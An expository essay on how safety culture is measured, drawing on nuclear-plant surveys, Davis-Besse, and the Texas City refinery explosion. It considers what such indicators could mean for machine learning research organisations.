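# Measuring safety culture in machine learning research

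## What safety culture is and how an indicator can fail

Safety culture is the set of shared values, assumptions and habits that determine how much weight a group gives to safety when it conflicts with other goals, such as output, speed or publication. The idea comes from the nuclear industry, and researchers and regulators have since applied it to aviation, oil refining, medicine and, more recently, machine learning. Nobody can observe a culture directly, so anyone who wants to know whether it is improving has to rely on indicators such as questionnaire answers, injury rates, published policies and delayed projects. Some of these change only when people act differently, while others change when people just describe their work differently, and the two kinds of change can look alike from outside.

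### The nuclear definition

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. That report left the term's meaning open and gave little guidance on assessment. INSAG's *Safety Culture* (INSAG-4), which the IAEA published in 1991, tried to provide a definition and more guidance. It defined safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues at nuclear plants get, "as an overriding priority", the attention "warranted by their significance".

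Observers can tell whether an organization puts safety first only when safety conflicts with another goal. INSAG gives the example of a plant that restarts late for safety reasons, where managers discuss the delay with staff, making clear that safety comes first. Without such a conflict, a plant that prioritizes safety may be hard to distinguish from one that doesn't.

INSAG accepted that personal dedication and a questioning attitude are intangible, but it started from the premise that they produce tangible signs, which can serve as indicators. Every later attempt at measurement relies on that premise, which INSAG did not test. INSAG predicted that everyone who read its description of a good safety culture would reply, "But this is what we do already", so it added an appendix of more than 140 questions. Some are much harder to answer well than others. One is whether the company has issued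 a safety policy statement. Another is whether anyone can identify a case in which attitude to safety was a significant factor in approving or rejecting a promotion to management. A company can write a policy statement quickly, but it can identify such a case only if one has occurred.

Safety culture requires more than written rules, and INSAG held that good practices are insufficient if people apply them mechanically. Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist, gave an example in *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture* (2014). Operators in New York did not wear their required safety glasses in manholes on a hot day because the glasses steamed up and they could not see what they were doing. An inspector who checked only the rulebook would have missed this. To find out what lies behind such cases, Schein recommended a colleague's method of asking a group of workers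 which rules are important, then when it is acceptable to break one of them, then why. The last answer tends to reveal what the group takes for granted.

### Safety climate

Safety climate is what members of a group say, at one moment, about how the group treats safety. It is the part of safety culture that questionnaires capture. Safety climate is the older concept, as *Conceptualizing the Contextual Dynamics of Safety Climate and Safety Culture Research* points out, and scholars still dispute how the two relate. The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced safety climate in 1980 with a 40-item questionnaire for workers in 20 industrial organisations in Israel. Managers at the time tended to blame workers for poor safety, and *A Safety Climate Framework for Improving Health and Safety* credits Zohar with turning attention to what management could improve.

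*Safety Climate in Organizations* (Griffin and Curcuruto, 2016) reviewed the research that followed. Safety climate is now usually defined as "shared perceptions with regard to safety policies, procedures and practices". Because the perceptions must be shared, survey answers describe a climate only if colleagues broadly agree. Griffin and Curcuruto describe climate measures as a snapshot that indicates the underlying culture, and note that numerous studies of "safety culture" actually use climate questionnaires. This mislabelling matters when a company publishes a staff survey as proof of its culture, because the survey shows only what staff were willing to say that month.

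### Three levels of culture

Schein's *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (4th ed., 2010) divides culture into three levels by how visible they are. The scheme is older than this edition, and the IAEA had already applied it to nuclear plants in *Safety culture in nuclear installations* (2002). The nuclear examples below come from that guidance, and the machine learning examples are hypothetical.

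| Level | What it contains | At a nuclear plant | In a research group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artefacts | Whatever a visitor can see or hear, including behaviour | A safety policy statement; use of safety equipment | A paragraph on risks in a paper |
| Espoused values | What members state that they believe | "Safety is the top priority" | "We take misuse seriously" |
| Basic assumptions | Beliefs so familiar that nobody argues for them | Meeting targets requires taking risks | If we hold this back, a rival will publish it next month |

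All three entries in a column can be true of one organisation at once. It can have the policy statement and managers who sincerely repeat the slogan, while its people still take risks to meet the target.

Schein warns that artefacts are easy to observe but very difficult to decipher. For example, the Egyptians and the Maya both built pyramids, but nobody could tell from the shape that the Egyptian ones were tombs and the Mayan ones were temples as well as tombs. Most indicators of safety culture either count artefacts or collect espoused values. In *A framework for the organizational assumptions underlying safety culture*, Packer (2002) found that the nuclear industry's literature covered those two levels well but assumptions poorly. Schein's remedy is to interview groups of insiders, which is practical at one power company but much less practical across a whole profession.

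The IAEA guidance proposes some indicators for the deepest level. One is how often staff report near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. The guidance takes this as a sign of how an organisation views mistakes, but that view still has to be inferred from a count of visible acts. A rise in reports can reflect an improvement, and the guidance warns managers that it may happen because staff have become more aware and less afraid.

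Schein's scheme counts behaviour as an artefact, so a cancelled product launch is on the same level as a safety poster. They differ in how many different assumptions could have produced them. Almost any company might put up a poster, but few would cancel a launch unless somebody with authority believed that safety could outrank revenue. Some safety researchers reject Schein's three-level model as poorly supported and prefer models built from behaviour, attitudes and management systems, but posters and cancellations differ in the same way under those models.

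### A profession without a plant

Machine learning research is more loosely structured than a nuclear operator, which has a site, a payroll and a regulator. Researchers publish mainly at large annual conferences, such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and less often in journals. Authors submit a paper by a deadline, and several other researchers review it, usually without knowing who wrote it. More senior reviewers then decide whether to accept it, within a few months of submission. Most reviewers are authors themselves. AI safety research is published in the same way. *Whose Safety?* (2026) identified 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 at the venues it covered, 97.1% of them at conferences on machine learning or language processing.

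Conferences control less than this suggests. An author can post a manuscript as a preprint on a public server such as arXiv before any review, and other people can build on it the same week. If a conference later rejects the paper, that does not remove the preprint from the server.

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, are partly outside this system. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI employ many researchers but publish only some of their work. They make their most consequential safety decisions, about which models to train and release, internally. They often do this under a safety framework, which is a published policy on which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or halts. Machine learning researchers, unlike doctors and reactor operators, do not need a licence that can be revoked.

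Several people have argued that the field needs a safety culture. In a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues listed organisational failure as a separate source of catastrophe, alongside misuse, racing between developers and loss of control. They warned against "safetywashing", in which an organisation overstates its commitment to safety. They also accepted that many employees of AI companies genuinely care about safety, but expected competition to override those values. If they are right, a staff survey at such a company could produce favourable and entirely honest answers that don't help predict what the company releases.

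David Manheim argues that other tools of safety policy, such as audits and standards, turn into box-ticking where people do not care about safety. He gives several reasons why a safety culture would be hard to build in AI. People disagree about what the risks are. Most of the harms are rare, lie in the future or fall on others, so researchers seldom get the reminders of danger that pilots and miners get. The field also inherited its norms from universities, where few people consider risks from their own work, and from start-ups that prize speed. He is cautious about measurement because he thinks audits are most useful once an organisation already prioritises safety, though before then they might make it common knowledge that the organisation does not.

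Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, proposed that developers of high-risk AI present safety culture to regulators as part of the evidence that their risks are acceptably low. That would require an agreed way to assess it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), safety audits of organisations are still uncommon in AI. Most existing assessments are of documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave 8 of 12 companies 10% or lower for risk culture. xAI, which scored 50%, had written that it might survey employees about future developments in AI. Such a grade describes the espoused level of safety culture, and in xAI's case it concerns only a possible survey.

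*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety emerges from a whole system of people, incentives, organisations and technology, and that isolated practices cannot secure it. This is a fair objection to buying a culture programme as a separate fix, but less of an objection to measuring culture, since the paper itself names relentless rush and "no bad news" among the preconditions of disaster.

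Borrowing a questionnaire from industry would be the easiest way to start, but there is evidence that general questionnaires are much less closely related to safety behaviour and errors than ones written for a single occupation. Zohar compared the two kinds in slides from a 2019 symposium at Oregon Health & Science University. In one comparison, the specific questionnaire accounted for 21% of the variation in safety behaviour and the general one for 10%. The version for hospital nurses included items such as giving medication on time even during busy hours. Its coefficient linking climate to medication errors was −0.70, compared with −0.32 for the general questionnaire (the minus sign means that a better climate went with fewer errors). General questionnaires do, however, allow comparison across industries.

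For machine learning, the mismatch goes beyond wording. A question about whether "management" puts safety first has a clear meaning at a power station, but a doctoral student might answer it about a supervisor, a department, a conference or the company that pays for the computing. INSAG-4 did include questions for research organisations, such as whether researchers track how others use their results and report potential misuse. But those researchers served an identifiable plant operator, who was formally responsible for safety, whereas a researcher who posts a preprint may not know who will use it. Schein thought that professions have their own cultures, which cut across employers and even countries. Researchers without a common employer may therefore still have a culture to measure, but the measure has to fit the decisions they make.

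### Indicators and their validity

An indicator is an observable quantity that someone uses as evidence of something they cannot observe directly, the way a doctor uses body temperature as evidence of infection. Leading indicators, such as the number of overdue inspections at a plant, are available before harm occurs. Lagging indicators count harm that has already occurred, such as injuries in the past year. INSAG recommended both kinds for power plants, including the number and severity of significant events (lagging) and the length of time safety systems were out of service (leading). When the feared accident is rare and very large, lagging indicators can look excellent until it happens.

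Construct validity is the degree to which an indicator measures what it is supposed to measure. A refinery's rate of personal injuries has poor construct validity as a measure of explosion risk, as the 2005 Texas City disaster showed. Hahn and Murphy (2008), citing an earlier review, noted that few safety climate questionnaires came with evidence of construct validity. They tested a six-item questionnaire in healthcare and nuclear energy by checking whether scores correlated with related things, such as safety policies and safety performance, and did not depend much on unrelated ones, such as respondents' general mood.

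Predictive validity is how well an indicator predicts later, independently measured outcomes. A staff survey has it if the plants with low scores this spring have more accidents next year by an inspector's count. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* would treat a factor in a climate questionnaire as important only if it predicts actual safety performance. An indicator can have either predictive or construct validity without the other. Nobody would define safety as tidiness, but the IAEA guidance reports that tidiness has proved a good guide to the general ethos of a plant.

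Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as evidence once people are rewarded for it. If a hospital pays bonuses for low error counts, staff may report fewer errors while making just as many. The IAEA guidance is more optimistic about rewards. It says that an activity becomes an important part of managers' performance once they are measured on it, and that choosing the indicators forces them to discuss what they are trying to achieve. It also concedes that indicators are often too easy to manipulate. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger presumably depends on whether improving the number is easier than improving safety. Kroll and colleagues describe the bad outcome as risk management that people perform as an end in itself, unconnected to any reduction in risk.

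### Five questions for any indicator

These definitions lead to five questions. One of the IAEA's suggested indicators, the percentage of corrective actions a plant has failed to complete on time, illustrates these questions.

1. *What behaviour must change for the number to move?* For the backlog to shrink honestly, people have to carry out repairs, which takes staff and sometimes a shutdown.
2. *What does it cost to move the number without that change?* Very little, if managers can extend their own deadlines.
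3. *What is the denominator?* The percentage covers only the problems that the plant has logged. A plant that stops looking for minor faults changes the total as well as the backlog.
4. *What independent outcome does it predict?* The backlog earns trust if plants with long ones later suffer more failures, by a count that the plants do not control.
5. *What happens once somebody rewards it?* If bonuses depend on the backlog, generous deadlines become normal, and the regulator has to start tracking changes of deadline too.

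The answers can change over time. An indicator that is easy to fake may still be informative until people have a reason to fake it, so it matters when they began to be rewarded for showing it.

The IAEA recommends a portfolio of indicators because no single indicator reflects something as complex as safety culture. It also describes how to merge several indicators into one index, but cautions that such an index becomes insensitive to changes in any one component and should contain about ten at most. A portfolio helps if its indicators fail in different ways, whereas ten documents from the same communications department would probably fail together.

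### An invented example

In this invented example, 100 research groups are careful and 100 are careless. A careful group is one that would give up something it wants for the sake of safety. 90% of the careful groups and 70% of the careless ones put a section on safety in their papers. Over the same period, 30% of the careful groups and 3% of the careless ones delay a release because of a safety concern. Before checking either indicator, an outsider who picks a group at random has a 50% chance of picking a careful one.

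| Sign | Careful groups | Careless groups | Chance of "careful" if the sign is present | Chance of "careful" if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety section | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |
| Safety delay | 30% | 3% | 91% | 42% |

Of the 160 groups with a safety section, 90 (56%) are careful. Of the 33 groups with a delay, 30 (91%) are careful. The strength of each sign depends on the ratio of its rate among careful groups to its rate among other groups. That ratio is about 1.3 for the section and 10 for the delay, even though the section is three times as common as the delay among careful groups. It would take about nine independent signs as weak as the section to match one delay.

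The last column shows the opposite pattern. A missing safety section is fairly strong evidence against a group, since most groups of both kinds write one. An outsider learns little from a missing delay, because 70% of careful groups had none either. Ranking groups by their delays would therefore be unfair to many careful ones.

These probabilities also depend on the share of groups assumed to be careful. If only one group in ten is careful, finding a safety section raises the probability that a group is careful from 10% to 12.5%, and finding a delay raises it from 10% to 53%.

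Rewards then change these rates. Suppose a conference begins to require the section, and careless groups come to include it as often as careful ones, at 90%. Seeing the section then leaves the chance that a group is careful at its starting value of 50%. Delays are harder to imitate, but rewards can still make them less informative. If praise for caution leads careless groups to relabel ordinary slippage, so that 15% of them report a safety delay, the chance that a group reporting one is careful falls from 91% to 67%. To get back to 91%, the outsider would need to know whether the release was otherwise ready.

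## Staff surveys at nuclear power plants

US nuclear power plants are an unusually good place to test staff surveys. The regulator and the industry collect the same performance data at every site, so researchers can compare employees' answers about safety with records of shutdowns, errors and inspection findings.

### Traits, questionnaires and full assessments

The *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists nine traits of a positive safety culture. In such a culture, leaders show commitment to safety in their decisions, and staff find and correct problems promptly. Everyone takes personal responsibility for safety, plans and controls work to keep it safe, and looks for ways to learn. People feel free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation, communicate with a focus on safety, and treat one another with trust and respect. They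 also have a questioning attitude, which means they avoid complacency and challenge existing conditions. The NRC cares about these traits particularly when safety conflicts with production, schedule or cost.

The NRC cannot enforce the statement, and it did not write the traits for use in inspections. It monitors plants' performance, which it treats as a possible sign of cultural problems, but it leaves the companies to monitor values.

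Companies often use questionnaires to measure safety culture. In a 2010 survey that covered almost the whole US nuclear industry, employees rated their agreement with statements such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals". Another statement was that people at the station "are routinely rewarded for identifying and reporting nuclear safety issues", which an outsider could check against records of who received rewards. Hardly any nuclear worker would dispute a third statement, "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns".

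Questionnaires like this usually start from experts' ideas of a good culture. For a newer example, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Development of a Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory*, researchers interviewed 10 specialists and compared the themes that came up with existing research and industry models. This makes the questions plausible, but testing whether the answers predict anything requires outcome data.

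The IAEA advises plants to combine questionnaires with interviews, focus groups, observation of people at work and a review of documents. The results can conflict, which is useful. For example, staff may rate maintenance highly while documents show that managers have postponed the same repair year after year. Full assessments of this kind are expensive. According to *Safety Culture Indicators* (Fleming and Cairns, 2024), organisations carry them out only every three to five years, and the results can seem subjective because they are usually not numerical.

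### The 2010 survey of US plants

Morrow, Koves and Barnes analysed the 2010 questionnaire in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (2014). Two of them worked for the NRC and one for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body that owned the survey data. The survey team invited about 100 randomly selected people at each site, including long-term contractors. Of the 6,333 people invited, 3,031 (48%) responded and 2,876 gave usable answers. The usable answers came from 63 sites, 97% of those operating in the country, an average of 46 per site.

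The questionnaire began with 110 statements. The researchers removed those that confused respondents, duplicated others or fitted poorly with the rest, leaving 60. These fell into nine groups, including management commitment, willingness to raise concerns, questioning attitude and training quality. Respondents answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the average was 5.61.

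For each site, the researchers compared the average score with 11 measures of performance in 2010, and again in 2011. Some of these measures draw on NRC inspections. When inspectors find a fault, they may also record an underlying cause. For example, if a worker did maintenance without an approved work order, the inspector may attribute this to a wider weakness in "human performance". If at least four findings in a year share a cause, and the NRC is concerned about how the plant is dealing with it, the NRC raises a "substantive cross-cutting issue".

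The table gives the correlations with the overall survey score. A minus sign means that sites with better scores had fewer problems, and bold type marks the statistically significant results.

| Performance measure | Same year (2010) | Next year (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | **−0.37** | **−0.27** |
| Safety allegations that site staff made to the NRC | −0.21 | **−0.36** |
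| Inspection findings with a recorded underlying cause | **−0.39** | −0.20 |
| Findings due to human performance | **−0.28** | −0.12 |
| Findings due to poor identification or correction of problems | **−0.37** | **−0.27** |
| Substantive cross-cutting issues | −0.23 | **−0.26** |
| Level of NRC oversight (1 to 5) | −0.23 | **−0.30** |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | **−0.27** | **−0.45** |
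| Rate of events due to human error | **−0.36** | −0.22 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | **−0.31** |
| Industrial accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Six of the 11 correlations were significant in the year of the survey and seven in the next year, but only those for unplanned shutdowns, problem identification and chemistry were significant in both. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 22 tests, so it is unlikely to explain the 13 found here, even though several of the measures overlap.

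The chemistry result is probably the most persuasive, because the concentration of impurities does not depend on anyone's opinion of the plant. The allegations are less independent of the surveys, since the employees who answer the surveys also make the allegations. Inspectors' judgements about underlying causes are more like a second measure of culture than a consequence of it.

Statements about personal responsibility were the least useful. Their scores averaged 6.54 out of 7, so sites barely differed, and the scores had little connection with most performance measures. Morrow and colleagues suggest that people rate their own attitudes more favourably than those of their colleagues or organisation. A questionnaire should therefore ask employees more about what happens around them than about how much they care.

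### How much the scores explain

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variance that two measures have in common. Suppose somebody predicts next year's shutdowns at each plant, first by assuming that every plant will match the industry average and then by using the survey scores. With a correlation of −0.27, using the scores reduces the total squared error by 7% (0.27 × 0.27 ≈ 0.07). For chemistry, where the correlation is −0.45, the reduction is 20%. Statisticians call this reduction "variance explained", but it does not imply that the culture caused the difference.

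These correlations are too weak to predict much about a single plant. If shutdowns and survey scores both followed a bell curve, about 59% of the plants in the lower half of the survey would be in the worse half for shutdowns the next year, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. For chemistry it would be about 65%. A low survey score would be about as informative about shutdowns as a safety section in a paper is in the invented example of the 200 research groups. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only 63 plants. The −0.27 for shutdowns is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.02 to −0.49.

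Morrow and colleagues got larger figures when they used the nine groups of statements together instead of the overall score. In 2011, the nine groups accounted for 48% of the variance in allegations and 27% in chemistry. However, nine random numbers per plant would account for about 15% on average in a sample of this size. The standard adjustment for this lowers the figures to 39% and 15%.

Studies in other industries have found links of similar strength. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) pooled results from 90 studies. Safety climate, meaning what employees say about how their organisation treats safety, had a correlation of about 0.5 with safe behaviour. The link was stronger for voluntary acts, such as helping colleagues to work safely, than for following rules. A group's shared safety climate had a correlation of −0.39 with accidents across six studies.

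The figure of 0.5 probably overstates how closely questionnaire answers track behaviour. In many of the studies, workers rated both the climate and their own behaviour, so anyone inclined to answer favourably would raise both ratings. Christian and colleagues also adjusted for unreliable measurement, which raised the average correlation between individual workers' perceptions and behaviour from 0.39 to 0.49. The nuclear figures in the table are not adjusted this way, and most of them come from records rather than from the respondents.

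### Do accidents change the answers?

Accidents and poor survey answers can also be correlated because accidents change the answers. Someone who has just seen a colleague break an arm is likely to rate management lower on safety. The answers then reflect a past accident and may not help predict the next one.

In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) separated studies by whether the injuries happened before or after safety climate was measured. Of the 53 results they gathered, 42 used earlier injuries and only 11 used later ones. For groups of workers, safety climate had a correlation of −0.29 with earlier injuries and −0.24 with later ones, a difference the researchers call very small. An earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke found the opposite pattern, with −0.22 for earlier injuries and −0.33 for later ones, although it mixed individual and group results. The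 evidence suggests that safety climate and injuries influence each other, but it doesn't show which influence is stronger.

Whether answers are more closely tied to past or later injuries also depends on the question. Employees' views of management's commitment to safety correlated at −0.30 with later injuries and −0.22 with earlier ones, so they were better at predicting injuries than at reflecting past ones. Questions about how dangerous the job is had a stronger correlation with past injuries, at −0.47, though in only three small samples. Beus and colleagues argue that such questions do not belong in a climate questionnaire, since firefighting is dangerous however well it is managed. Including them makes a questionnaire look more valid than it is.

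The correlation between survey results and later injuries also weakened as researchers counted injuries over longer periods, so one survey cannot be used to measure a company's culture for years afterward.

The nuclear survey ran from mid-June to mid-August 2010, so many of that year's problems had already occurred when employees answered. The 2011 figures avoid this because they cover a period after the survey. Morrow and colleagues describe the same-year relationships as generally stronger, but for the overall score the average correlation was about the same in both years (−0.26 and −0.27). If the answers had merely reflected recent problems, the correlation should have been weaker in 2011.

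Another possibility is that a plant's old, unresolved faults made employees unhappy in 2010 and caused shutdowns in both years. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare plants with the same record in 2010 and see whether those with lower survey scores did worse in 2011. The study did not include that comparison, and it warns that its data cannot establish causation.

This matters most in fields where the worst accident has not happened yet. If employees mainly adjust their answers after accidents, a survey would give little warning of the first one.

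### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity about the size of a football in the steel head of the reactor vessel. Leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the high-pressure coolant.

The head had been corroding for years. Staff had seen rust and boric acid deposits on it, and rust particles had clogged air filters inside the containment building, but nobody had traced these signs to their source. Managers had also repeatedly postponed a modification that would have made the head easier to inspect and clean.

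The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2004 that, before the discovery, the NRC had considered the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer and had therefore done fewer inspections and asked fewer questions about the plant's condition.

That rating came from the NRC's ordinary oversight, not from a staff survey like the one in 2010. Davis-Besse is therefore better evidence about the records researchers use to check surveys than about surveys themselves. Those records include the NRC's level of oversight, which is one of the 11 performance measures in the table. If employees at Davis-Besse had given negative survey answers in 2001, a researcher comparing them with the NRC's rating would have concluded that the answers were wrong. Such errors in the ratings could make a good survey look weak, or make a bad one look strong if employees and inspectors overlook the same things.

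A survey might well have missed the corrosion too. Employees who have worked around boric acid deposits for years can come to see them as normal and sincerely say that their plant puts safety first. A document review would have been more likely to reveal the problem, because the plant's records showed that the modification had been postponed.

Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform, is a more direct example of a survey failing to give warning. Workers there completed a safety survey that showed a generally positive culture. The platform then had a serious incident in 2004, and investigators found several problems with its safety culture. Fleming and Cairns take this case from work by Stian Antonsen, who compared the two assessments. Investigators who know that something went wrong are likely to find faults, so the contrast may be exaggerated, but the case still shows that a serious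 incident can follow a favourable survey.

In response to Davis-Besse, the NRC revised its oversight process in 2006 to pay more attention to safety culture. Inspectors now record underlying causes as part of that effort.

### Grading plants and managing culture

Fleming and Cairns argue that organisations should use indicators of safety culture to find things to improve, not to grade themselves or others. They collected 154 indicators from railway, energy and chemical industry sources, and asked panels of specialists to judge how clear, practical and relevant each one was. Only 27 passed this review. Most of these describe practices, such as whether managers deal with hazards promptly even when that is expensive. Very few are numerical. A numerical indicator such as the number of near-miss reports can rise for many reasons, including a manager demanding a certain number each month.

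One reply is that some grading is unavoidable, because a regulator with a limited number of inspectors has to decide which plants to visit first. A survey that predicts even 7% of the variance might help with that decision. Fleming and Cairns accept that the specialists' choices also need testing. Nobody has yet shown that the 27 items the specialists kept predict accidents better than the 127 they rejected.

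However, the nuclear results support the objection when surveys are used to judge individual plants. Many plants with low scores performed well, and Morrow and colleagues note that there is no established threshold for a healthy culture. Regulators could reasonably respond to a low score by inspecting the plant, but not by fining it. If low scores led to fines, managers would coach staff on how to answer, and the survey would lose much of its value.

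Kroll and colleagues have a more basic objection. If safety depends on the whole system, as they argue, accidents can happen even when every component works as designed, and managers cannot use culture as a tool. Their example is the Challenger space shuttle, which exploded in 1986. Some people at NASA and its contractors knew about the risk beforehand, but the knowledge was scattered across many teams. A survey that averaged answers within each team could have given every team a good score even though crucial information was not being passed between teams.

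This is a good reason to survey contractors as well as employees, and to ask whether warnings reach the people who can act on them. A survey can help managers prepare for problems even if it gives them no control over culture. Checking the scores against plant records keeps a survey from becoming one of the empty rituals that Kroll and colleagues criticise. Their objection is strongest when a manager treats the score as a target. The nuclear data do not imply that raising the average from 5.6 to 6.0 with a poster campaign would prevent any shutdowns. Changing who has the authority to stop work might prevent some, and might raise the score as a result.

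### What a survey of this quality requires

The first requirement is a defined population. The nuclear survey team had lists of personnel at each plant and drew names at random. If the team had posted an open link online, people with strong views would have been more likely to answer, and the team could not have calculated a response rate.

The response rate should be high, because people who are frightened or overworked may be the least likely to reply. The nuclear survey's response rate was 48%, which leaves room for this bias. The number of respondents at each site also matters, because employees at the same plant often disagreed with one another. The published statistics imply that only about 6% of the variation in individual answers was between plants. With 46 respondents per site, a plant's average score had a reliability of about 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 10 respondents it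 would have been about 0.37, which would make it hard to compare small research teams.

Respondents also need to be confident that nobody can identify them, and leaving out names is not enough. The nuclear questionnaire asked people which plant and work group they belonged to and whether they were contractors. Chemistry staff made up 3% of respondents, or one or two people at an average site. A manager who saw the results for each work group could easily have guessed who gave which answers, so whoever runs a survey should withhold results for groups that small.

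The hardest requirement to meet is an outcome measure that the organisation does not control. The NRC has its own inspectors and years of comparable data from dozens of sites, and it still had a favourable view of Davis-Besse. An AI company could copy the questionnaire in a week, but outsiders would need a comparable, independent record of the company's safety performance to find out what its scores predict.

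## Injury rates at Texas City and error reports in hospitals

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Eight months earlier, the refinery had reported its best injury rate ever, and BP's executives mistakenly took falling injury rates as evidence that the refinery was becoming safer. In a study of medication errors in hospitals, the best-led units appeared to make the most mistakes. This interpretation of the count was also wrong, but for a different reason.

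### What the injury rate measured

Workers at Texas City were restarting a processing unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without draining any, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapour ignited. Everyone who died was in or near office trailers close to the stack.

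The refinery's main safety measure was the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers per year. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), this rate leaves out deaths. A contractor died in a fall at the refinery in May 2004. That July, managers told a visiting BP executive that the rate was the "best ever". Two more workers died that September. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far might also be the best ever.

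BP executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved. The injury rate was also the only safety measure in the refinery's 2003–2004 bonus scheme, which based 10% of the bonus on safety and 50% on cost categories.

After the accident, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents such as falls and car crashes, which usually hurt one person at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions caused by things like corroded pipes, failed alarms and overfilled vessels. Explosions are so rare that in a normal year they add nothing to the injury rate. For example, a refinery with 2,000 workers and 20 recordable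 injuries has a rate of 1 per 100 workers. Preventing 10 falls would halve that rate, even if nobody repaired the gauge on the tower.

BP had good reasons to track injuries. Driving accounted for 70% of its workforce deaths in 2003, and its record on personal safety improved. Other companies also judged process safety by their injury figures. But BP had less excuse than most, because it had acknowledged after three serious incidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000 that injury figures could "provide a false sense of security".

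### Warning signs before the explosion

Baker and colleagues collected other figures that BP had for all five of its US refineries. The Texas City figures include near misses and leaks, which the industry calls "loss of containment".

| Texas City refinery | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 399 | 493 | 607 |
| Reported near misses | 701 | 1,292 | 1,801 |
| Major incidents | 2 | 2 | 5 |
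| Overdue inspections | 2,105 | 1,641 | 1,788 |

Leaks rose by 52% in two years. Part of that rise could be due to better reporting, since near-miss reports more than doubled over the same period. However, major incidents also increased, and deaths and fires that do $30 million of damage are hard to hide. The refinery's equipment was also out of service more often.

There were fewer overdue inspections in 2004 than in 2002, so this seemingly natural leading indicator of explosions would have given little warning here. The counts were also hard to compare between refineries. The Toledo refinery counted every overdue measurement point on a pipe, whereas the Carson refinery counted whole piping systems, which can contain thousands of such points. The Cherry Point refinery reported no overdue inspections from 2000 to 2004, but the panel's consultants doubted its records and found many overdue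 pipe inspections when they visited.

A staff survey identified the hazard better than injury rates did. In late 2004, consultants from the Telos Group surveyed 1,080 employees at Texas City and interviewed 112. About two months before the explosion, they reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" and said workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about catastrophic accidents. The head of the refinery accepted the findings, but BP's refining executives had already ordered a 25% budget cut for 2005, and he got less than half of it reversed.

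The most specific warning was that operators had filled the same tower above the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of the startups over the previous five years. The refinery's computers had recorded this, but managers did not review the records and operators did not report the overfilling, so a count of such reports would have been zero.

### Four tiers of process safety events

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation of the March 23, 2005, Explosion and Fire* (2007) recommended that the United Steelworkers union and the industry's trade association, the American Petroleum Institute (API), create a standard set of process safety indicators. The API first published the resulting standard, Recommended Practice 754, in 2010, and it is now in its third edition. It sorts indicators into four tiers. The examples below illustrate the tiers and are mostly based on Texas City.

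| Tier | What it covers | Example | Who defines the indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with greater consequences | The 2005 explosion | The standard |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A small leak that causes a minor injury | The standard |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | Liquid rises above a tower's safe limit, but none escapes | Each company |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management systems | The share of safety repairs finished on time | Each company |

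Tiers 1 and 2 are lagging indicators, and Tiers 3 and 4 are leading ones. *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, compares the tiers to a pyramid. Small events are more common than large ones and tend to come first, so a rise near the bottom of the pyramid may mean that a worse event is coming.

This reasoning requires people to notice and report the small events. BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, reported 10 major incidents from 2000 to 2002 but no "high potential" incidents, BP's term for events that would probably have been major if they had gone slightly differently. Smaller events should outnumber major ones, so their absence suggests that people were not noticing or reporting them. The small events must also share causes with the large ones. Falls and explosions mostly have different causes, which is why a low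 injury rate was misleading.

Another criticism is that outsiders can easily compare companies only on Tiers 1 and 2, which count releases that have already happened. Keim, who testified to the Chemical Safety Board for the API, said that organisations need precisely defined indicators to compare themselves with one another. The standard provides precise definitions only for those two tiers. Tier 1 events are also too rare to show a trend at most individual sites. Cherry Point, for example, had one major incident in six years. Tiers 3 and 4 could give earlier warning, but each company chooses its own indicators, so a regulator cannot easily use them to rank companies. Companies also struggled with these tiers, and Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, reported that users had asked for more guidance on them in the second edition.

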